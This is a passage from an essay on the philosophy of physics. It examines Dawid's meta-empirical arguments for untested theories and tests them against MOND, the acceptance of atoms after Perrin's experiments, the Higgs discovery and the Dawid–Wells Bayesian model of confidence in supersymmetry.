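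Dawid replied in 2020 that meta-empirical confirmation gives scientists a reason to pursue alternatives rather than suppress them. The theorem supports him. If nobody looks for rivals, nobody will find one, however many exist, so the failure to find one confirms nothing. The strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search is, so a string theorist who wants to use the argument should want well-funded people trying to overturn string theory. Oriti worries that in practice, a community's belief that there are no alternatives discourages people from looking for them. Dawid's reply shows that this would be a misuse of the argument, but it doesn't make the misuse less likely.

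### Modified gravity as a test case

The method would be worthless if it supported every theory with enthusiastic followers, so Dawid and a co-author have applied it to modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, a theory that most cosmologists reject. Stars far from the centre of a galaxy move faster than Newton's laws allow if the galaxy contains only the matter we see. The usual explanation is that it also contains invisible dark matter. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the laws instead. Astronomers faced the same choice between an unseen mass and a new theory when they tried to explain Mercury's orbit.

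Newton's theory gives the acceleration of a star at distance $R$ from a mass $M$ as $a = GM/R^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Milgrom suggested that when accelerations are far below a tiny value $a_0$, about $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ metres per second squared, the rule becomes $a^2/a_0 = GM/R^2$. A star moving in a circle at speed $V$ has an acceleration of $V^2/R$. Put that into the new rule and the distance cancels:

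$$V^4 = G M a_0$$

The speed no longer depends on how far out the star is, which matches what astronomers see. The formula also ties a galaxy's rotation speed to its visible mass, and later observations fit this relation closely. MOND's defenders add that different phenomena yield the same value of $a_0$. They also complain that dark matter is unfalsifiable, because its supporters can adjust its amount and distribution to fit any galaxy.

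They are making two of Dawid's arguments without using his terms. The first, a no-alternatives argument, is that if dark matter isn't science, MOND is the only scientific theory left. The second is that MOND explains far more about galaxies than the one fact Milgrom designed it to explain. But neither argument succeeds by Dawid's rules.

Future experiments could refute specific proposals about what dark matter is. The charge of unfalsifiability would rule dark matter out only if no possible data could count against any fully worked-out version of it. Cosmologists can't yet derive everything that dark matter implies for galaxies, but the number of possible theories doesn't depend on what they can currently derive. MOND's defenders could retreat to the weaker claim that dark matter will never explain the regularities in galaxies naturally, without a lot of adjustment in computer simulations.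 But there is no reason to think that the right theory must yield these regularities by a simple derivation, since they may well emerge from the messy history of how galaxies form. MOND's unexpected explanations don't support it enough either. They were supposed to be evidence that few rivals are possible, but dark matter is already a well-known and well-developed rival. Dark matter also accounts for observations of galaxy clusters and of radiation from the early universe, which MOND explains badly.

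So the method can give a negative verdict, for reasons that follow from how it works. But this was an easy test. Dawid and his co-author started from cosmologists' low opinion of MOND, so a positive verdict would have counted against the method. A more impressive test would have been to apply it to a theory whose reputation was still unsettled and then see how the theory fared.

The argument for MOND fails because its supporters exclude a known rival using a constraint that the right theory need not satisfy. Rovelli and Oriti make the same objection in the case of string theory, against those who exclude loop quantum gravity because it does not unify the forces. Dawid's defenders can reply that unification has a good track record in physics, whereas the demand for simple derivations in astronomy has none. That may be a good reply, but it again depends on track record.

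### Probable, or only worth pursuing?

Dawid maintains his position in a more recent article for general readers, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*. He argues that string theory has earned trust by means other than experiment. In his view, its viability can become probable without a test because, over decades, physicists have found no viable alternatives and the theory has kept yielding unexpected results.

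Several critics think arguments like these show only that string theory is worth pursuing. On this view, a physicist can sensibly spend a career on the theory while thinking it improbable, because the reward would be so great if it were right. Cabrera's *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* analyses the whole dispute in these terms. Ruiz de Olano's *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?* raises the same question using an older example, J. J. Sakurai's 1960 theory of the strong nuclear force.

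Dawid had already given two answers to this in 2017. The first is that people have other reasons for working on a theory, such as the job market or the convenience of developing what already exists, but these tend to pull in different directions, and the strongest reason is still that the theory is likely to be viable. The second is that fundamental physics has little practical use, and people do it because they want to know what the world is like. It is worth knowing that an impact from space probably killed the dinosaurs, even if no one ever settles the matter. Likewise, if string theory is probably viable, that is worth knowing now. This is a good reason to ask how likely string theory is to be viable, but it doesn't show that the probability is high, and a modest probability would be enough for deciding who should work on what.

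String theory's incompleteness is a further difficulty. In a blog post, *The Chronic Incompleteness of String Theory*, the mathematician Peter Woit, a long-standing critic, takes up Dawid's own phrase "chronic incompleteness" and says the problem is starting to look very serious. The incompleteness weakens the no-alternatives argument, which applies when physicists have a theory that solves a problem and have found no other that does. If they haven't completed string theory, they don't yet know that it solves the problem. They have a promising candidate and no other that they consider equally promising, which is weaker evidence than the theorem assumes.

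Other critics focus on the track record of past theories. Van Dongen (2021), in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, finds it awkward to treat general relativity and the Standard Model as precedents for string theory, and expects string theorists to use Dawid's arguments to justify their dominance of the field. Nowry (2024), in a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, argues that the missing supersymmetric particles undermine the meta-inductive argument in particular. Around 1900, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had a theory of the aether, the supposed medium for light, which physicists have since rejected. Nowry contends that Dawid's three arguments would have supported that theory as well as they support string theory. If he is right, any success rate has to include the aether as well as the Standard Model. Physicists of Poincaré's generation were also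 debating the existence of atoms, which was later confirmed.

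## Atoms: how an invisible thing came to count as discovered

Scientists argued for about a century over whether atoms exist, and most stopped within a few years of 1908, though nobody had yet seen one. Dawid (2020), in *The Role of Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment in the Acceptance of Atomism*, argues that meta-empirical reasoning had by then become an unspoken part of what scientists meant by confirmation. If he is right, string theorists who want such reasoning to count towards confirmation are not asking for anything new. But the experiments that ended the argument were also very good, so his claim depends on how much they left undecided.

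### Why chemists could do without atoms

In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that each element has its own kind of atom, with its own weight, and that atoms combine in small whole numbers. This explained regularities such as the one found in the two gases carbon forms with oxygen, where one gas contains twice as much oxygen per gram of carbon as the other. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius replied that chemists could test only the regularities themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* explains that H₂O can stand for two atoms of hydrogen joined to one of oxygen, or merely for two standard combining weights of hydrogen to one of oxygen. The second reading, which doesn't require atoms, worked just as well in the laboratory.

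Chemists also could not say how heavy one atom was compared with another. Water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If its formula is HO, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if it is H₂O, sixteen times as much. Weighing the ingredients can't settle which formula is right. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, thinks that difficulties like this one lay behind much of the scepticism about atoms. The French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of vapours in the hope of fixing atomic weights, got conflicting results, and said in 1836 that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. His complaint was that measurement had failed to determine the quantities in the theory, though people often quote the remark as an example of prejudice against invisible things. In the sentence before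 it, he had said that what chemists called atoms were really groups of molecules.

Organic chemists had largely solved the problem of formulae by the 1860s. The simplest formula for acetic acid is CH₂O, but chlorine can replace its hydrogen in four ways. Three of the products are acids much like the original, containing chlorine in the proportions 1:2:3, and the fourth is a different sort of substance. The formula therefore needs four hydrogens, one of them unlike the rest, so chemists doubled it to C₂H₄O₂. Atomists could also explain why some substances, called isomers, contain the same elements in the same proportions but have different properties. They said that the atoms were arranged differently. However, no theory of the time connected the arrangement of atoms with chemical behaviour, so atomism could accommodate isomers but had not predicted them. Brown (2015), in *Chemical atomism*,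 finds that scientists did not generally demand to see atoms before believing in them, but that the usefulness of atoms in chemistry did not convince them either.

The kinetic theory of gases gave atomists a better argument. It treats a gas as a great many molecules flying about and colliding, and from 1859 James Clerk Maxwell made it a precise statistical theory. It explained the laws connecting a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. It also made the counterintuitive prediction that a gas's viscosity, its resistance to flow, does not depend on its density, and experiments confirmed this. These explanations did not work without molecules.

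But the theory also made a prediction that failed. It implied that a molecule's energy is shared equally among the $n$ independent ways it can move. The heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume, should then be $(n+2)/n$. Molecules that only travel through space have $n = 3$, which gives 5/3, or about 1.67, but the measured ratio was 1.4. Five ways of moving would give 1.4, but the light that gases emit showed that their molecules must also vibrate, which makes $n$ larger and the predicted ratio too small. Maxwell said in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

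Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and energy, had no such trouble because it didn't depend on assumptions about what matter consists of. By the 1880s chemists could use it to predict which way a reaction would go, which atomists had never been able to do. Its second law says that heat never flows by itself from a cold body to a hot one. The kinetic theory implied that exceptions were possible but extremely improbable, and nobody had observed one. A capable scientist in 1890 could reasonably think that thermodynamics was the more promising theory.

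### Maxwell, Mach, Ostwald and Duhem

Maxwell kept working on molecules despite the failed prediction, and in 1875 he published a defence of them in *Nature*, admitting that he had no experimental proof. Peter Achinstein's *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory* describes Maxwell's alternative to such proof as a method of "physical speculation". Maxwell knew that a hypothesis that fits the facts counts as verified only until someone invents one that fits them better. He therefore assumed as little as he could, only that a gas is a system of moving parts that obey the laws of mechanics. He supported this assumption by pointing out that those laws had already succeeded in astronomy and in the study of electricity. This is a meta-inductive argument, and he did not consider it a proof. He then worked out what the observations implied about the parts and acknowledged what the theory could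 not explain, including the heat ratios. He also kept his claims about molecules separate from claims about the ultimate constituents of matter, a distinction that Charalampous examines in *The Confined Atom*.

The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach objected to atoms on principle. He thought that science describes experience as economically as possible, and that the atom is an aid to calculation that physicists should not mistake for a thing behind the appearances. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald thought chemistry needed only energy. His programme, energetics, treated physical and chemical changes as transformations of energy, and atoms as a needless picture added to laws that already worked. But energy is no easier to see than an atom, and van Fraassen points out that the energeticists had to invent new kinds of energy for particular cases. Jean Perrin, the French physicist whose experiments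 later decided the matter, made the same complaint in 1906. According to *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), he said that energetics had "degenerated into a pseudo-religious cult".

Pierre Duhem had a more basic objection. He held that a physical theory should classify experimental laws in a compact mathematical form, not explain them by hidden things. He also denied that an experiment could prove a hypothesis by refuting its rival. That method works in geometry when two propositions are contradictory, since one must be true if the other is false, but physicists never face such a choice because they can't be sure they have listed every possible hypothesis. Kyle Stanford named this the problem of unconceived alternatives almost a century later. No experiment on atoms could have shown that the list of hypotheses was complete, as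 Duhem required.

### Einstein's relation

Tiny particles suspended in water never stop jiggling. In the late nineteenth century Léon Gouy showed that this Brownian motion persists no matter how one changes the surroundings. The motion is puzzling because the water's viscosity should soon bring a moving particle to rest. Atomists supposed that water molecules keep striking the particle from all sides, and that the impacts don't quite cancel. Early attempts to check this by measuring the particles' speed failed because a particle changes direction too often for anyone to follow its real path.

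In 1905 Albert Einstein found a way to avoid speeds altogether. Suppose that a weak force $F$ pulls on each particle. A sphere of radius $r$ in a liquid of viscosity $\eta$ then drifts at a speed of $F/(6\pi\eta r)$, a rule known as Stokes's law. The drift crowds the particles together on one side, and their random motion spreads them out again. Einstein assumed that suspended particles exert a pressure just as gas molecules do. If there are $c$ of them per unit volume, the pressure is $cRT/N$, where $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ the temperature and $N$ Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance (about 2 grams of hydrogen or 18 grams of water). The drift and the spreading balance only if the diffusion coefficient $D$, which measures how fast the particles spread, is

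$$D = \frac{RT}{6\pi\eta r N}$$

The average squared distance that a particle moves along one direction in a time $t$ is $2Dt$. So

$$\langle x^2\rangle = \frac{RT\,t}{3\pi\eta r N}$$

Everything in the formula except $N$ can be measured with a thermometer, a microscope and a clock. In one of Perrin's experiments, which eCampusOntario describes, the particles had a radius of 0.52 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and he marked their positions every 30 seconds. With the modern value of $N$, the formula gives a typical displacement of about 5 micrometres in that time, which is easy to see under a microscope. If water were perfectly continuous, as if its molecules were infinitely small and infinitely many, $N$ would be infinite and the formula would give a displacement of zero.

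### Perrin's measurements

Perrin argued in 1901 that the kinetic theory's success in explaining gases was weak evidence for molecules, because physicists had built the theory to explain gases. But the theory also gave rough values for the size and number of molecules, and he thought the case would be strong if quite different phenomena led to the same values. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, traces the experiments of 1908 and 1909 back to this idea.

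Perrin began with a method of his own. The atmosphere gets thinner with altitude in a regular way, and he expected suspended particles to do the same if they behaved like very large molecules. Let $m'$ be the mass of a particle minus the mass of the water it displaces, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $n_0$ and $n$ the numbers of particles at two levels a height $h$ apart. The kinetic theory implies that

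$$n = n_0\,e^{-Nm'gh/RT}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{RT}{m'gh}\,\ln\frac{n_0}{n}$$

He made tiny spheres of equal size from gamboge, a yellow resin, let them settle in water, and counted them through a microscope focused at different depths. With spheres 0.212 micrometres in radius, the counts at heights of 5, 35, 65 and 95 micrometres were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. The number roughly halved with every 30 micrometres of height, as the exponential law requires. The natural logarithm of 100/12 is 2.12, $RT$ is about 2,440 joules at room temperature, and such a sphere weighs about 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons in water. Dividing 2.12 × 2,440 by that weight and by the 90 micrometres between the top and bottom levels gives a little over 7 × 10²³ for $N$.

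Perrin's first published figure for Avogadro's number was 6.7 × 10²³. By October 1908 he had completed three series of experiments with particles of different sizes, about 13,000 particles in all, and each series gave about 7.05 × 10²³. Critics questioned whether Stokes's law, which he had used to find the particles' size, held for such small spheres. According to the Einstein Papers Project, he checked that it did.

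Meanwhile, The Svedberg in Sweden, Max Seddig in Germany and Victor Henri in Paris had each tried and failed to verify Einstein's formula. Seddig blamed his own method, but Henri concluded that the formula did not apply to the particles he had filmed, so electrical forces might also be causing the motion. Perrin had to give up either the formula or the molecular explanation, and at first he suspected the formula. Colleagues persuaded him to test it with particles whose radius he already knew. He and his students recorded about 3,000 displacements, and the formula gave the same value of $N$ as before, 7.05 × 10²³. He then tested Einstein's companion formula for how far the particles rotate and found a similar value.

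### Why the agreement mattered

Other physicists were determining $N$ by methods that didn't involve suspended particles. For example, passing a current through a solution deposits a standard amount of hydrogen for every fixed quantity of charge $F$. If this amount contains $N$ atoms and each carries one unit of charge $e$, then $Ne = F$, so anyone who measures $e$ can calculate $N$. Coko reports these values from 1908 and 1909.

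| Phenomenon | $N$, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | about 70 |
| Perrin's particles at different heights | 70.5 |
| Displacement of Perrin's particles | 70.5 |
| Charge of the electron, measured at Cambridge | 43 to 96 |
| Charge of the electron, from radioactivity | 62 to 77 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 61 (Max Planck) and 77 (H. A. Lorentz) |

The modern value is 60.2, so Perrin's figures were about 17 percent too high. His two results are also less independent than they look, because he used the same particles for both and any error in their radius would affect both results. The other values are more impressive because several of the experimenters were working at the same time as Perrin without knowing his results, so they could not have adjusted theirs to match. In his book *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed thirteen ways of finding $N$, including one based on the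 blueness of the sky.

The results might easily have disagreed, as the formula for the heights shows. A physicist who ignored the kinetic theory might have expected the particles, which are denser than water, to sink to the bottom. Then $n$ would be zero at every higher level and $N$ would be infinite. Or the physicist might have expected the particles to spread evenly. Then $n$ would equal $n_0$, so the logarithm and $N$ would both be zero. Any value between these extremes was possible, and only the kinetic theory gave a reason to expect one near 7 × 10²³.

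Suppose, using invented numbers, that if there were no atoms, a method could give any value within a millionfold range, with each tenfold step equally likely. The chance that its result would fall within 20 percent of a figure already obtained is then about 3 percent. The chance that three independent methods would all do so is about 1 in 40,000.

Ostwald eventually accepted atoms, a change that Achinstein (2007), in *Atom's Empirical Eve*, credits to the experiments of Perrin and of J. J. Thomson, who had discovered the electron. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Perrin's work especially impressed Ostwald because it needed only the kinetic theory's central assumptions. Earlier estimates of $N$ had required extra guesses, for instance about the shape of molecules. The chemist Walther Nernst wrote in 1909 that the kinetic theory "begins to lose its hypothetical character". By the time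 leading physicists met at the Solvay Conference in Brussels in 1911, there was little room for reasonable doubt. Mach still resisted in 1910, when he told Planck that if physics required belief in atoms, he would rather not count as a physicist. Duhem, who died in 1916, never accepted atoms.

### Did the data do it alone?

The one-in-40,000 calculation covers only the possibility that the agreement was a coincidence. It doesn't cover the possibility that a theory without atoms, which no one had thought of, could also explain why the same number turns up in all these phenomena. As Dawid says of theories in general, confidence that there is no such alternative has to come from somewhere other than the data.

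Suppose that before the experiments, atoms had a probability of 50 percent, an unknown theory that predicts the same agreement had 5 percent, and possibilities that would make the agreement a coincidence had the other 45 percent. The measurements nearly eliminate that 45 percent. The probability of atoms rises to 50/55, or 91 percent, and stays there however many more methods agree, because the unknown theory predicts their agreement too. If the unknown theory had started at 25 percent, the probability of atoms could not have risen above 67 percent. So Dawid is at least right that anyone who became nearly certain of atoms in 1909 must have thought such a theory very unlikely.

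Achinstein thinks ordinary evidence was enough. He requires evidence to make a hypothesis more probable than not. In his reconstruction of Perrin's argument in *The Book of Evidence* (2001), the atomic hypothesis is already at least as likely as not before Perrin's result, which raises its probability further. Van Fraassen finds it surprising that an argument meant to justify belief in atoms should start by assuming so much belief in them. Achinstein can reply that there was plenty of earlier evidence, such as Gouy's elimination of outside causes for Brownian motion. That is fair, but it assumes that Gouy's list of causes was nearly complete. Achinstein's starting probability therefore includes the same judgement about unconceived alternatives that Dawid wants to make explicit.

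Van Fraassen interprets the episode as a measurement. On his view, a good theory must allow scientists to determine each of its quantities by experiment, using the theory's own equations if necessary, and different ways of determining a quantity must agree. Perrin's work completed this task for the kinetic theory. Perrin's starting point was not neutral, because he assumed that a visible grain behaves like a large molecule, which he wrote that one could not assert "without hesitation". He also pointed out that if one experiment gives $N$ as a function $f$ of some measurable quantities and another gives it as a function $g$ of others, one can write $f = g$ and leave out the atoms. The equation still connects Brownian motion with the decay of radium. For van Fraassen, the result showed that physicists should go on modelling matter with atoms, and whether to believe in atoms was a separate question.

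This describes much of what Perrin did, but assuming molecules did not guarantee his result, because the measurements could have disagreed. Someone who accepts $f = g$ without atoms has to leave the link between radium and resin grains unexplained, along with a similar link for every other pair of methods. That position is consistent and close to Duhem's, but most scientists found it too implausible.

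Even if scientists had to judge unknown rivals improbable, they may not have done so for Dawid's reasons. A failed search for alternatives can't have counted for much, since the main alternative, thermodynamics without atoms, was flourishing until Perrin's experiments. Those experiments damaged it in the ordinary way, by contradicting it. A grain that rises in the water gains energy, which must come from the heat of the surrounding liquid, and the strict second law forbids this. The unexpected-explanation argument fits the history better. Physicists had devised the kinetic theory for gases, and it also explained the behaviour of resin grains and the colour of the sky. But these explanations came with measured numbers, so the meta-empirical argument and the ordinary one use the same facts. The timing counts against giving the meta-empirical argument too much credit, because atomism had been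 explaining things it was not designed to explain since the 1860s, and Ostwald still did not accept atoms until the measurements were available.

Perrin's molecules were hard elastic spheres obeying Newton's laws, and within twenty years quantum mechanics, a previously unconceived alternative, had replaced them. A physicist who had concluded in 1911 that the kinetic theory had no possible rival would have been wrong. But the new theory kept both molecules and $N$. Chen and Hricko argue that Perrin's work justified only a minimal belief, that atoms and molecules exist as discrete particles too small to observe. Laboratories have since produced images of single atoms. *The Milky Way's Supermassive Black Hole* (2017) mentions these images when comparing Perrin's case for atoms with the case for a black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

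### Theories that have no data

People who work on untested theories can take some encouragement from this history. For most of the nineteenth century, atomism made few predictions that its rivals did not share, and the doubters had good reasons, but it was still worth pursuing. Physicists kept adding assumptions until the theory was specific enough about molecules for someone to measure them. Van Fraassen observes that the idea of atoms could never have been tested without those additions. A string theorist can fairly say that their theory may be at a similar stage.

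The confidence people had in atoms after 1908 doesn't carry over to string theory. Perrin's two values from Brownian motion could have differed by a factor of a thousand, whatever he believed. The two calculations of a black hole's entropy could also have disagreed, but neither was a measurement. For atoms, measurement had already ruled out coincidence and the main rival, so people had to rely on judgement only about unknown theories. The case for string theory rests almost entirely on that kind of judgement.

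Atomism is also hard to classify in the track record that Dawid's meta-inductive argument needs. It counts as a success if the theory is only that matter consists of discrete particles, but as a failure if the theory includes the claim that those particles are hard spheres obeying Newton's laws.

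## The Higgs boson and supersymmetry: one success and one failure

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has provided two cases that are easier to classify than atomism. Before it started running, nearly all particle physicists believed that the Higgs boson existed, and many expected collisions to produce the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. Experimenters announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 but have found no partner particles.

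### Why physicists expected the Higgs boson

In the Standard Model, particles carry the forces. The photon carries electromagnetism, and the W and Z bosons carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The equations have a gauge symmetry, which means one can change certain quantities by different amounts at different points in space and time without changing the physics. This symmetry lets physicists get finite answers from calculations that would otherwise produce infinities, but it requires the force-carrying particles to have no mass. The photon has none, whereas the W and Z each weigh more than eighty times as much as a proton. Adding those masses directly to the equations breaks the symmetry and brings the infinities back.

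In 1964 several physicists, including Peter Higgs, proposed that a field fills all of space and that particles acquire mass by interacting with it, which would let the equations keep their symmetry. If such a field exists, it can vibrate, and the vibration would show up as a new particle, the Higgs boson.

Dawid (2015), in *Bayesian perspectives on the discovery of the Higgs particle*, reconstructs the case for the particle as a chain of no-alternatives arguments. Physicists knew of no plausible alternative to quantum field theory for describing interacting, fast-moving quantum particles. A consistent theory of that kind had to be renormalisable, meaning that physicists could absorb its infinities into a few measured quantities. Only gauge theories seemed to allow this, and a gauge theory could accommodate the observed masses only with something like a Higgs field. Physicists applied this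 reasoning only to the claim that some kind of Higgs particle existed. They still disagreed about whether it was elementary or made of smaller things, whether there were several, and whether supersymmetry came with it.

Physicists also trusted the Higgs hypothesis because similar predictions had succeeded. According to Dawid, experimenters confirmed all the other predictions of the Standard Model between 1974 and 1994, and physicists had trusted those predictions for the same sort of reason. He describes the trust in the Higgs as remarkably high but gives no figure. Not everyone shared it, and Stephen Hawking bet another physicist $100 that no one would find the particle.

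The successful prediction counts in favour of the method, but the case for the Higgs was stronger than the case for many untested ideas. Wolf argues in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* that an appeal to past success is most convincing when established theories and data would be inconsistent without the new idea, and weaker when the idea merely explains something. The Higgs met the stricter condition because without it, or something else that does its job, the Standard Model gives probabilities greater than 1 for certain collisions between W bosons at energies the LHC could reach. Physicists could therefore be confident that something new was there, even if it turned out not to be a Higgs boson. Such an inconsistency doesn't guarantee that the new idea is right, since the established theory may be wrong instead, as Newton's theory of gravity was when it and the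 known planets could not account for Mercury's orbit.

### Five sigma

A Higgs boson decays almost at once, so experimenters count the collisions whose debris could have come from one and compare the total with what known processes would produce. In December 2011 the excess was close to 4 sigma, or four standard deviations. In July 2012 it reached 5 sigma, the level at which particle physicists by convention announce a discovery. The new particle's mass is about 125 GeV. (Physicists give masses in units of energy. A proton has a mass of a little under 1 GeV, and 1 TeV is 1,000 GeV.)

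If there were no new particle, an excess of at least 5 sigma at a given mass would occur about once in 3.5 million experiments. The statistician Dennis Lindley wondered why physicists required such strong evidence, and *Higgs Discovery two years on* (2014) reprints the message that put his question to other Bayesians. One reason is that a chance excess could appear at any mass in the range searched. Dawid estimates that this multiplied the risk of a false alarm in the Higgs search by about 100, which raises it from about 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 300 at 4 sigma, but only to about 1 in 35,000 at 5 sigma.

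Some theorists thought the 4-sigma result was practically a discovery. Earlier experiments had left only a narrow band of possible masses for the Higgs, and the excess lay inside it, so these theorists saw no reason to allow for false alarms at other masses. Experimentalists replied that trust in the Higgs should not influence a search for it. Dawid thinks only the theorists' position makes sense in Bayesian terms. But the experimentalists' rule is more useful for testing whether the earlier trust was justified. If physicists had lowered the standard because they already believed in the particle, its discovery would have been a weaker check on that belief.

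*10 years after the July 4 statistical discovery of the the Higgs* (2022) opposes reporting a probability that the Higgs exists, such as 99.99 percent. It notes that physicists believed in the particle before they built the collider. Such a figure would combine that earlier belief with the new data.

### Supersymmetry and naturalness

Supersymmetry gives every known particle a partner whose spin, a kind of built-in rotation, differs by half a unit. The electron's partner is the selectron, quarks have squarks, and gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force, have gluinos. If the symmetry were exact, a selectron would weigh the same as an electron and physicists would have seen it long ago. The symmetry must therefore be broken in a way that makes the partners heavier. The theory doesn't fix how much heavier, so their masses could lie anywhere up to the Planck scale, around 10¹⁹ GeV, where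 the quantum effects of gravity become important.

The naturalness argument put them near the bottom of that range. In the Standard Model, the square of the Higgs boson's mass is roughly the sum of a starting value $m_0^2$ and a contribution from the heaviest particles that affect it. If those particles have masses near the Planck scale, then in units of GeV

$$100^2 \approx m_0^2 + (10^{19})^2$$

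The two terms on the right have to cancel to about 34 digits. No law forbids this, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence. Supersymmetry removes most of the problem because a particle and its partner contribute with opposite signs. The remaining coincidence is small only if the partners are not much heavier than the Z boson, whose mass $m_Z$ is 91 GeV. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, estimate this coincidence at roughly one part in $\tilde m^2/m_Z^2$ for partners of mass $\tilde m$. At 3 TeV, this is about one part in 1,000.

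Physicists had other reasons besides naturalness to expect partners. The lightest of them could make up dark matter. The calculated strengths of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces also converge at very high energy, and they meet much more closely if the partners exist. This suggests a grand unified theory, in which the three forces are aspects of a single one.

Experimenters found no partners at LEP2, an earlier collider at CERN, and have found none at the LHC. According to Dawid and Wells, the searches exclude squarks and gluinos up to about 3 TeV, and partners that do not feel the strong force, such as selectrons, up to about 0.5 TeV. They call these figures much oversimplified, since the real limits depend on how each partner would decay and whether the detectors would register the decay. The limits are well below the LHC's collision energy of nearly 14 TeV because the quarks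 and gluons that collide carry only a fraction of each proton's energy.

### How far should confidence have fallen?

Many physicists lost much of their confidence in supersymmetry after these results. Dawid and Wells, a philosopher and a physicist, built a model to see how much they should have lost. They consider four possibilities: that the world has low-energy supersymmetry, grand unification, both or neither. They then take account of six observations:

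- The known particles of matter fit the patterns that grand unified theories require.
- The strengths of the three forces converge at high energy.
- The energy scale of the weak force is 16 orders of magnitude below the Planck scale.
- No one has seen a proton decay, as grand unified theories predict it eventually will.
- The Higgs boson's mass is below 150 GeV.
- Searches at LEP2 and the LHC have found no partners.

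The model also includes five unconceived alternatives, which could explain some of these observations without supersymmetry or grand unification. Each can be present or absent in each of the four possibilities, which makes 128 combinations.

Dawid and Wells base their starting probabilities on a judgement about past success. They suppose that about one in 40 theories that look as promising as supersymmetry, before anyone considers the particular arguments for it, turns out to be viable, which is 2.5 percent. They raise this to 10 percent for the theory's mathematical appeal, its link with string theory and its possible explanation of dark matter. Their pessimist starts at just over 1 percent and reaches 5 percent. Dawid and Wells give the observed convergence of the forces a probability of 1 if both supersymmetry and grand unification hold, 0.2 if only grand unification holds, and 0.001 if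 neither does, unless some unknown theory explains it. They give the failure to find partners a probability of 0.5 if low-energy supersymmetry is right.

The model gives these probabilities for low-energy supersymmetry:

| Physicist | Before LEP2 and the LHC | After |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 82% | 61% |
| Neutral | 69% | 54% |
| Neutral, but doubtful about naturalness | 63% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 22% | 19% |

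Optimists and pessimists differ mainly in how likely they think an unknown theory is to explain the evidence. For instance, the optimist gives an unknown explanation of the convergence a weight of 1.25 percent, and the pessimist gives it 5 percent.

Most of the support for supersymmetry comes from grand unification, and surprisingly little from naturalness. Without the naturalness argument, the neutral physicist's earlier figure would have been 57 percent instead of 69. Dawid and Wells explain that the strength of such an argument depends on the chance that something unknown explains the apparent coincidence. If that chance is 1 percent or more, it hardly matters whether the coincidence is one in 10⁴ or one in 10¹⁶.

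The later calculation leaves out naturalness, because the versions of supersymmetry not ruled out by the searches no longer solve that problem. The other new results nearly cancel out. The failed searches alone would lower the neutral physicist's figure from 57 to 40 percent, but supersymmetry had predicted a light Higgs boson, and the boson's measured mass brings the figure back up to 54 percent.

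Dawid and Wells conclude that the earlier confidence had a rational basis and that substantial confidence is still reasonable. The second conclusion depends heavily on the 0.5 probability they assign to the searches finding nothing even if low-energy supersymmetry is true. They get this number by giving half of the prior probability to "split" supersymmetry, in which some partners are far too heavy for the LHC to produce. Split supersymmetry still counts as low-energy supersymmetry by their definition, but it is not what most people had hoped to find. If the probability were 0.1 instead, the neutral physicist would end at 19 percent.

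Balázs, Buckley and colleagues (2012), in *Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?*, studied a much more specific version of the theory and found that data from LEP and the early LHC had cut its odds by a factor of about a hundred. This is compatible with the smaller drop in Dawid and Wells's model because, as with Vulcan, the searches lowered the odds of a precise hypothesis much more than those of a vague one.

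The earlier confidence also assumes that unknown explanations are independent. The neutral physicist allows about a 2.5 percent chance that an unknown theory explains the pattern of particles, and the same chance that one explains the convergence of the forces. If these are independent, the chance of both is only about 1 in 1,600. But a single unknown theory might explain both, as grand unification with supersymmetry does. If the chance of such a theory is 2.5 percent, the neutral physicist's figures become about 29 percent before the searches and 23 percent after. So confidence of around 70 percent was defensible only for someone with good reason to think that no such theory was likely to exist.

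### Sakurai's theory of the strong force

Even someone who gave supersymmetry a 23 percent chance could have thought the search worthwhile. Fischer (2023), in *The Promise of Supersymmetry*, says a research programme is worth pursuing if it could plausibly yield a large gain in knowledge for a manageable effort. Physicists used naturalness to argue that supersymmetry met both conditions. Naturalness gave them an important problem to solve and implied that the partner particles were light enough to find.

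Ruiz de Olano uses an older theory to argue that physicists sometimes want meta-empirical arguments to show only this much. In 1960 J. J. Sakurai proposed a gauge theory of the strong force, modelled on the successful theory of electromagnetism, with five force-carrying particles. Beyond the crudest approximation his calculations gave infinite answers, so he couldn't make precise predictions to compare with the plentiful data. He could make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the force between two kinds of particle would attract or repel. Experiments had shown that the force between a pion and a proton or neutron is attractive in some combinations and repulsive in others, and nobody knew why. Sakurai's theory accounted for this, and for several other puzzles that he hadn't designed it to solve.

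This is close to Dawid's unexpected-explanation argument. Sakurai put the probability that a theory gets ten yes-or-no questions right by luck at 1 in 1,024. That figure is too low, because it assumes that the questions are independent and that he didn't pick the ones his theory could answer.

Sakurai also did not think the theory was right as it stood. Its symmetry required the force-carrying particles to have no mass, but his explanations required them to be heavy. The Higgs mechanism later solved the same problem for the weak force. Sakurai called the problem "perhaps the most serious objection to our theory" and hoped that publication would prompt someone to solve it. He claimed only that the theory was "at least worth trying to work out", and he listed twelve things to try.

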